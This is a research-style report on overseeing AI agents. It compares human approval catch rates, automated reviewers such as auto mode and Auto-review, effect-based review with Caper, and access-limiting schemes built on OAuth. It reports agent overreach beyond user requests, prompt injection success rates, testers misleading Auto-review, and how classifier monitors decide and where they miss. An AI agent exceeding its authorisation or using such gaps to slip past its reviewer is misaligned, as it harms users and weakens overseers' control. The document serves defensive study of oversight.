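The setting may also have lowered the catch rate. Testers were working in a disposable environment, not on their own projects, so some may have understood the command and approved it because nothing there was worth protecting. Salerno and colleagues found that the environment an agent runs in and the risk of the action both affect practitioners' permission decisions. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at their own desks. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

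The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, it's unclear whether about one tester in seven is careful and would catch nearly every such command, or whether every tester has about a one-in-seven chance each time. In the first case, a company could look for the careful people and give them the sensitive approvals. In the second, adding a reviewer would help more than that, but not much, since two people who each catch 13.6% independently would together catch about 25%.

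### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

Yan tested adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Such people are more likely to connect an agent to a mailbox than to a code host. Yan recruited them through an online research service on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid each $10. After Yan applied exclusion rules set in advance, 113 people remained.

Reviewers supervised an assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven overreached, with no attacker involved. Each action's description stated its effect in ordinary language, with the amount, data or recipient, and hid the technical tool name behind an icon.

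Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval for every action.** Thirty-four people answered all 18 prompts.
- **Screening by a model.** Forty-four people answered ten prompts. A language model had already allowed the other eight actions.
- **Standing rules.** Thirty-five people first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

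People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and wrongly denied 5.9% of the necessary actions. When a model screened the actions, people blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

The screening model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions. Participants therefore made every decision that counted towards the 53.9%, so the result doesn't measure how well a model decides alone. Yan had also generated the model's decisions before the study, so all 44 participants saw the same ten prompts.

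### What happened to the standing rules

Participants who wrote standing rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions (39.6%), even though they wrote the rules calmly, before the assistant proposed anything. After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the screening group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

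Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. The "ask" rules produced prompts for 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran without a prompt under "allow" rules, bringing the total that ran to 148.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the same 35 people chose "never" for that category. They couldn't have known in advance that it would block only overreach, and broad "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions over the whole study.

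It is harder to explain why people who had written rules were so much more willing to approve. They approved every one of the seven actions more often than people who had written none:

| Overreach action | Approved, no rules written | Approved, after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
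| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Part of the gap could arise because participants who felt strongly about private messages could write "never", which left only the more relaxed ones to answer the prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. It also doesn't explain the spending result, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and still approved the lounge pass almost twice as often as the group without rules.

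Writing the rules may have felt like the protective step, and later prompts like a formality. Yan's data can't confirm this, because the study didn't ask people why they approved. Participants did sometimes change their minds. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar actions, and in 56 cases someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the action. They approved 24 of those prompts. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling is a poor sign of protection.

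Nearly everyone approved the airport call, probably because it seemed helpful and cost nothing. Without that call, the catch rate for the group asked to approve every action would be about 68% instead of 60%. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the user didn't mind it.

Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later extended recruitment for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller. Because the 19 people this added to the final sample might have differed from the earlier participants, Yan repeated the analysis on the original sample of 94, only 16 of whom had written rules. The gap between the standing-rules group and the group that approved everything was 25.0 points (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the late recruits did not create it.

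The study was also limited because the assistant spent no real money and read no real messages, and the average session took about 11 minutes. The four broad categories may also have led people to choose "ask", since no rule could allow a taxi but refuse a lounge pass.

### The catch rates side by side

The table also includes Wauters's game and the plainest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, where volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful requests. The false-denial rates cover only requests that a person saw.

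| Test | Who answered | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were harmful | Catch rate | False-denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Varied, sometimes over 50 | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval for every action | 34 people outside software | 18 | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan, screening by a model | 44 people outside software | 10 | 70% | 53.9% | About 11% |
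| Yan, prompts after "ask" rules | 35 people outside software | 10.9 on average | 52% | 33.2% | Not comparable |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | 20 volunteers | 12 | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Wauters | Self-selected players | About 10 | 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

The 11% for Yan's screening group is calculated from the 3.1% of necessary actions that participants' refusals stopped. Only three of the 11 necessary actions reached participants as prompts, so they refused about 11% of the necessary actions they saw (3.1% × 11/3). Those three involved spending or deleting, which people may refuse more readily than a calendar entry.

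Wauters's players knew that the game was testing them, and many were quick to refuse. In 45% of cases, they blocked a routine command that clears old build files. A developer who refused routine commands that often at work would soon have to stop using either the agent or the prompts.

### Why the rates differ

The gap between 14% and 60% has at least five possible causes, and most of them change together from one study to the next.

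Harmful requests were far rarer in Anthropic's experiment than in the others. Psychologists have shown that rarity alone makes people miss more targets when they search pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that began this research, in which cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

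*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they make fewer false alarms as well as fewer catches. They don't necessarily get worse at recognising targets, but they do look at fewer objects in each picture. If permission prompts work the same way, the false-denial rate should fall along with the catch rate. This is another reason the false-denial rate would be useful, but Anthropic published only the catch rate. People in the picture searches still caught 70% of the rare targets, so rarity may account for only part of a 13.6% catch rate.

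The effect of the number of prompts is hard to separate from the effect of harmful requests being rare. A dangerous command that arrives after 50 harmless ones comes late in the session and is also the first harmful request in more than 50. Either effect, or tiredness, could explain why the catch rate in Anthropic's test fell from 17% to 5%. But even the early testers caught only 17%, so a long session can't explain most of the gap between Anthropic's results and those of the other studies.

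Yan's study allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly assigned people to review either every action or only those a model referred to them. The second group answered fewer prompts, a larger share of which were harmful, and knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They still caught a slightly smaller share of the harmful requests than the first group did. When harmful requests are already common, making them more common seems to do little to help reviewers catch them. The result doesn't extend to daily use, where one request in a thousand might be harmful.

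Plain wording may have helped Yan's participants, because "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. But all three groups read the same descriptions, and their catch rates at prompts still ranged from 33% to 60%. No study in the table compared a command with a plain description while keeping everything else the same.

Anthropic's testers did much worse than people outside software, but the tasks were so different that this is only weak evidence that expertise isn't decisive. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people of different skill levels within one study, though its 36 participants reviewed a coding agent's finished work, not its requests for permission. The agent sometimes delivered code with a planted defect that the available checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. The share rose from 17% among beginners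 in Python, the language used, to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People who review code carefully may not be as careful with permission prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, most careful code reviewers often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

The studies also differ in whether participants had anything to do besides judge requests. Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and Wauters's players also had no other task. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and each prompt delayed them. An experiment on a related question also found low detection among people with other work to do. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete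 with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Experts did worse than others in some of the tasks.

Divided attention may therefore be the main reason for Anthropic's low figure, but the published data can't separate its effect from that of harmful requests being rare. An experiment could give half the participants a coding task along with the prompts and the other half only the prompts, then vary how many requests are harmful within each half. Until someone runs it, 60% is a reasonable guide to what people catch when reviewing a short list of plainly worded actions, and 14% is a better starting point for prompts that interrupt other work.

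### Running a small test

A team that uses an agent can measure its own catch rate. Suppose 20 developers use the setup from the earlier example, in which an agent labels bug reports and can read the complaints mailbox. The team could plant a request to post a public comment quoting a customer's email, alongside a legitimate request to post a comment asking which version of the product the reporter uses. The two requests look alike and need the same permission, so nobody can score well by refusing all comments.

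The prompts should come from a test copy of the agent's application, connected to empty accounts. Approving or refusing a planted request must do nothing except create a log entry. The team should know that a test will take place during the month, but not the day or the subject. Each person gets one planted request at a random point in a normal task, and an explanation straight afterwards. The organiser decides in advance how to count someone who asks a colleague instead of approving or refusing.

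Reviewers' self-assessments can't replace a record of their decisions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 79% of the defective solutions they had failed to fix.

Now suppose that six of the 20 developers refuse the planted request. The catch rate is 30%, but a sample of 20 leaves much uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples, gives the range as:

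(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.30), *n* is the number of people (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The team can conclude that its prompts fail to stop a substantial share of harmful requests, but it can't tell whether its developers are closer to Anthropic's testers or to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. Even if all 20 people had refused, the interval would start at 84%. Narrowing the interval for the 30% result to five points either side would take about 320 people.

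Extra requests per person add less information than they seem to. Suppose each developer also answers ten legitimate requests and the team refuses eight of the 200, a false-denial rate of 4%. One cautious person might account for all eight, which is why Hossain and colleagues warn against treating repeated decisions as independent. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the effective number of answers is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, and the interval around the 4% estimate widens from 2–8% to 1–11%.

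A second test on the same people measures something different because they now expect to be tested. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this increase, and the added alertness may be brief. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people.

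Planted requests might therefore be more useful as regular training than as a single test. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) found that people labelling medical images missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images that came with feedback had a more even mix of normal and abnormal cells. The share of abnormal cells in the real images stayed at 20% throughout. Nobody has shown that this kind of practice also helps people reviewing permission prompts.

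To use the result, the team has to guess how often harmful requests occur. If its developers answer 10,000 prompts a month and ten are harmful, a 30% catch rate lets seven through, with an interval of five to nine. At a 4% false-denial rate, the developers would also refuse about 400 legitimate requests that month. A test with twenty people is enough to show that this team shouldn't rely on prompts alone to protect its customers' email, but it is too small to choose between two prompt designs.

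## Letting an automated reviewer decide

A team whose developers miss most planted requests can have an automated reviewer answer approval prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's reviewer is called auto mode, and the equivalent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex is called Auto-review. In both, one language model decides whether another may act. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the company's reviewer blocked the same share throughout.

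### The order in which auto mode decides

Many of the agent's actions never reach the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code takes each action through these steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. Claude Code checks the stored rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets the action run.
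2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, as well as edits to files in the project folder. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, go to review instead.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and can look for another way to do the task.

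Auto mode suspends the broad allow rules for all shell commands, package managers' "run" commands, and interpreters such as Python. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that one can still let a destructive command through. A separate setting sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

Some calls go straight to the user, and the classifier can't approve them. An organisation can require a prompt for particular connector tools, which reach external accounts such as a mailbox, and the maker of an MCP server can mark a tool as needing the user's own answer.

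### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of the tool calls because that is where an attacker's text arrives. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection.

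Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real overreach cases when the explanations and results were included. It missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

With this design, the classifier often can't identify where something came from. In the running example, it would receive the text of a public comment but not the customer's email that the agent copied it from. By default, auto mode blocks public comments containing sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that audience. To apply that rule, the classifier would have to identify the words as a customer's from the comment alone. These limits apply to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now run the check instead.

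### Blocks the user can and can't lift

A user can lift most blocks by describing the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. No instruction lifts the built-in block on data exfiltration, which covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier normally doesn't decide on recognised commands to delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user instead, and refuses the command if they don't answer within two minutes.

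Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and manual prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent carry on with other work.

### Who gets auto mode by default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the last week of March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, a notice on the news site 9to5Mac. In current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Exceptions include users who have saved a different choice, organisations that have turned auto mode off or use Anthropic's configuration for health data, and unattended runs, which start in Manual mode.

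On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This later change matters more to someone connecting a mailbox. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the safety data it published covers only Claude Code.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, approves or refuses the agent's requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with use inside OpenAI, where 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720.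 After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that rules and built-in exemptions leave undecided | Those that would otherwise wait for a person's approval |
| Does the reviewer receive tool results? | No | Yes |
| Does it receive the agent's explanations? | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
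| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after three in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| Status | Default in most new interactive sessions | Optional |

Auto-review has more information to use when it needs to trace a file or a name to its source, but that information can include text an attacker has written. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

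The first row of the table matters for connected accounts because a call that needs no approval goes ahead without review. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls to MCP servers and connected apps go to review only if the tool's annotations (labels describing what it does) or its approval settings require it. The user of a mailbox tool should therefore check whether its "send" function is set to require approval.

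### How much the reviewers catch

The companies that make these products ran or commissioned all the tests in this table.

| Test | Reviewer | Who ran it | Harmful actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | Auto mode | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real overreach | Auto mode | Anthropic | 52 | 83% |
| Synthetic data leaks | Auto mode | Anthropic | 1,000 | 94.3% |
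| Synthetic attacks, after changes | Auto mode | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not reported | 93% |
| Synthetic overreach | Auto-review | OpenAI | Not reported | 90.3% |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), while human testers blocked 13.6% of them. Anthropic reports that the testers had blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding those six would raise the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%. People who review as those testers did would therefore add almost no protection as a second check.

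The test on real overreach is the hardest of these tests and the closest to ordinary mistakes. It uses 52 actions that Anthropic employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite shared history.

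Anthropic's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. A slower second pass re-examines only the actions the first pass flags. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. With the second pass, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overreach. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

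Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave auto mode's classifier more information about the code and its surroundings. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so it probably understates the new version's miss rate. On attacks that Apollo had kept back, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks had also started at 12%, it would now be about 8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02).

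Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer, so auto mode had very few attacks left to stop. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which might do better.

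### Flagged sessions and the choice of mode

In real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded the harm in each session, and Anthropic counted only harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, where the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data.

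Users chose their own mode, so this comparison isn't randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to live systems. In that case, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six serious harms. If the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

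### Five harmful requests

A catch rate of 89% sounds reassuring for one request and less so for several. Suppose an agent makes five harmful requests over a few months, and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.89, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.56 = 0.44

The reviewer would therefore let at least one through about 44% of the time. At the paid testers' catch rate, at least one would get through almost every time.

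Real requests aren't independent. If all five were the same request and the classifier always treated it the same way, the chance of any passing would be only 11%, but if one passed, all five would. Most sets of requests probably fall between this case and full independence. An agent that looks for another route after a block may also make several attempts at one harmful goal, which is a good reason to bring back approval prompts after three blocks in a row.

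An automated reviewer would still be a large improvement for the team in the earlier example. At auto mode's published rates, the reviewer would let through about one of the team's ten harmful requests a month instead of seven, and block about 40 legitimate requests instead of 400. This is only a rough estimate, because auto mode's catch rate and false-denial rate come from different tests.

### Judging a command by its effects

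Auto mode decides whether to allow a command before it runs, mostly from text. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues, whose *Shall We Approve?* gave the earlier example of an ambiguous build command, tested a system called Caper that runs the command before reviewing it. Caper saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command with the network switched off, and records what happens. A reviewing model then gets a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any secret files the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

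The researchers, from Singapore Management University, used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 programming tasks in which an agent that carries out a reasonable request carelessly could, for example, leak a password or delete data. The second, which the researchers built, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damages a file the user never mentioned. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

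| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Ordinary-looking commands: tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as its classifier instead of Anthropic's default, Claude Sonnet 5, so these scores don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The agent was a third company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The 14.8% is a share of all tasks, including those in which the agent never tried anything harmful, so it can't be compared with the 17% miss rate on real overreach.

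The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is fairer because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. On the second set, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins, so it couldn't tell them apart. A stricter reviewer would not have solved this. When Caper's reviewing model had the whole conversation but no report of effects, it cut harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins.

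Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the test it did best on, and ran each task only once. They also did not test Caper against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### Effects that no sandbox can undo

Caper can restore files because they are inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues state that effects outside it, such as network requests and changes at a remote service, happen before the reviewer decides and can't be undone, so they switch the network off. That makes it safe to try a build command, but it helps little when the command sends an email. The email can't leave without the network, so the report can show only that the command tried to connect. Turning the network on would let the email reach its recipient before the reviewer could object.

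The researchers suggest sending the agent's requests to a stand-in for the real service, which records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The reviewer could then check the recipient and the wording before anything left the computer. But a stand-in can't show what the real service would do next. If a short comment on a project tells a bot to release a new version, the stand-in would record the comment but not show that it triggers a release.

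Caper also reviews only shell commands. When an agent calls a mailbox or code host through an MCP tool, Caper leaves that call to the agent's own software. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because such a call usually contains the change it will make, such as an email's recipient and text. A reviewer that works from text can therefore judge these calls more easily than a build command, though the reviewer may still not know where the text came from.

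An agent can undo some remote changes with a second request, such as reopening a bug report it closed, though a colleague may already have acted on the closure. Reviewing an email is useful only before the agent sends it, because it can't be taken back afterward.

### The argument for keeping people in the decision

Wang and colleagues argue that people will remain indispensable however good reviewing models become, for three reasons. First, a reviewer has to compare an action with what the user wanted, but instructions are often vague. "Fix this bug", for example, doesn't specify which files the agent may delete. Second, only the user knows some of the missing information, such as which customer's details are confidential, and no model can supply it by reasoning harder. Third, a reviewing model can also be misled, perhaps by the same text that misled the agent.

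Their supporting claim that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe no longer holds up. Auto mode was available as a preview before their April 2026 cut-off. By the end of that month, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI.

The point about vague instructions has held up much better. When auto mode missed real overreach, it was mostly because the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment. Users can supply some of that information in advance by listing trusted destinations and sensitive data in auto mode's settings, so people still make the judgement, but they make it once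 and in writing.

OpenAI's testers showed that the reviewer can be misled. Withholding tool results from the classifier removes one way for hostile text to reach it, and the Trajectory Labs test suggests that the newest agents are seldom fooled in the first place. But the attacks in that test were optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who targeted current models might do better.

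The argument's weak point is its assumption that users act on what they know when they answer a prompt. A user may be the only person who knows that a file is confidential and still approve sending it, because they were busy with something else when the prompt appeared. For routine commands, the published results favour the automated reviewer by a wide margin. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in March that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

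Automated review and human approval can be combined, because ask rules still force a prompt in auto mode. The developer's team could leave builds and tests to the classifier and require a person's approval for every outgoing email and public comment. Those prompts would be few, and each would be for an action nobody can undo. But fewer prompts don't guarantee closer reading. In Yan's study, people who answered only the requests a model referred to them still approved 46% of the overreach.

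## Giving the agent less than the user's access

A human or automated reviewer may approve a harmful request, but an agent that lacks the necessary permission can't carry it out. Some ways of narrowing an agent's access take a few minutes on a settings page, while others depend on unfinished standards or on changes that each service would have to make.

### Fewer permissions, fewer repositories

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing anything through a connection, and limiting it to one repository keeps it out of all the others. GitHub supports both limits through GitHub Apps and fine-grained tokens. Many other services offer only broad, predefined permissions. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads if another connection lets it post or send data.

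The main cost is a return to the settings page whenever the task changes. Parkinson and colleagues propose automating this. Their agent would start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the price would rise as the session came closer to a forbidden combination: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of these three that the session would have, the system multiplies the price by:

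1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses any request that would give it all three. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because what the agent read may still be in its working text. The system would have refused the developer's original setup, which combined public bug reports, a complaints mailbox and the ability to comment. Parkinson and colleagues present the idea as a research agenda and have not tested how well it works.

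### An account for the agent

An agent with its own account starts with no rights, and an administrator adds the ones it needs. The agent therefore doesn't inherit the user's rights, such as an administrator's power to change settings. GitHub Apps can already work this way. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving agents a managed identity and narrowly defined roles, and warns that an agent without them may read or change sensitive data that nobody intended it to reach. Microsoft sells software for managing such identities, but the same reasoning applies to its competitors' products.

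Someone has to create the account, review its rights and close it when the agent is no longer in use. A shared account also needs enough rights for everyone it serves, as described earlier.

Setting up accounts one by one is slow when a company runs many agents on another company's platform. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) describes a draft, whose contributors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the platform would vouch for each agent with a signed statement. A service's administrator would decide once to trust the platform, and the service's own policy would then determine what each agent could do. The draft has no formal standing as a standard, and it covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it wouldn't replace the grant a user gives.

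### Short-lived tokens for one service

A token can specify the service it is for, called its audience. If a token's audience is an MCP server, a dishonest operator of that server can't use the token at the code host, provided the code host checks the audience. MCP requires protected servers to make this check. A short lifetime further limits the damage if someone steals the token.

Neither measure restricts the agent while it holds a valid token. Short lifetimes also mean that a long job may outlast its first token. South notes that the agent's software then needs a way to renew its access without gaining more than the job requires.

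A thief can still use a stolen bearer token until it expires. Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that an existing standard called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, which the software must prove it holds each time it uses the token. This protects against someone who copies only the token, but not against prompt injection, because the agent's own software is the rightful holder of the key.

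The July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules made six refinements, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* groups under discovery, validation and long-lived workflows. According to the article, one deployment may involve several MCP servers and authorization servers, with databases or business software behind them. A user who wants short-lived, single-service tokens has to check for them at each of these connections.

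### Exchanging a token and naming the agent

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets software trade one token for another. The software sends the authorization server the token it has, optionally with a credential that identifies the agent, and the server checks what it receives and issues a new token. An MCP server could use this to trade a token meant for itself for one meant for the code host, if the code host's authorization server accepts the exchange.

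The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the code host sees only the user. With delegation, the token also identifies the agent, in a field called "act", short for actor. In this invented example, "dev-17" is the developer:

| Field | Before the exchange | After, with impersonation | After, with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sub": whose access it is | dev-17 | dev-17 | dev-17 |
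| "aud": which service should accept it | mcp-server | code-host | code-host |
| "scope": permitted kinds of action | issues:write | issues:write | issues:write |
| "exp": when it expires | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| "act": who is acting | None | None | label-agent |

The scope is the same in all three columns, so if the code host ignores the "act" field, the agent can close every bug report in the repository with either new token. Naming the agent restricts it only when the service enforces a rule that depends on the name, such as "label-agent may add labels but not close reports". An exchange can also request a narrower scope, but that restricts the agent whether or not the token names it.

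In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, so that agents prove what a user has delegated to them and remain distinguishable from that user. The paper also recommends that services leave sign-in and permission decisions to a dedicated authorization server. A company could then manage its agents' access in one place, and employees would have fewer approvals to give. South also identifies a gap in delegation between agents. When one agent handed part of its work to another, there was no clear way to ensure that each agent in the chain received less access than the one before.

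Some products now support token exchange for agents. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reports that FusionAuth, which manages sign-in for other companies' applications, added it in version 1.70 in November 2026 to limit agents' permissions and preserve audit records. The services that receive the new tokens still have to take the agent's name into account.

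### Where the standards stand

Token exchange doesn't by itself include a step for the user to approve a particular agent. Senarath's draft, whose token identifies both user and agent, would add one. The consent screen would show the application, the agent and the scopes. The agent would then have to prove its identity before it received a token, and the authorization server would check that it was the agent the user had approved.

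This draft never became a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, but a working group must adopt it before it can become the group's own work. Senarath's remained an individual submission, and its last revision, from August 2025, expired in February 2026. Two months later, WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) described what appears to be the same proposal as a new draft, so a vendor's description is not reliable evidence of a draft's status.

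The OAuth working group has many proposals to review. In June 2026, one participant had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). The chair replied that documents the group had already adopted would take priority. The same participant said that agents needed a more capable mechanism than the "sub" and "act" fields, and called auditing a gap.

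Participants also disagreed about whether OAuth can be extended far enough. Hardt, who edited the original standard, told the meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents and that three deployments were already using an alternative called AAuth. Another participant warned that replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade and wanted to improve existing systems in the meantime. The group's 2026 charter text, circulated on an IETF mailing list, covers work on agents that act for users, including across organisations.

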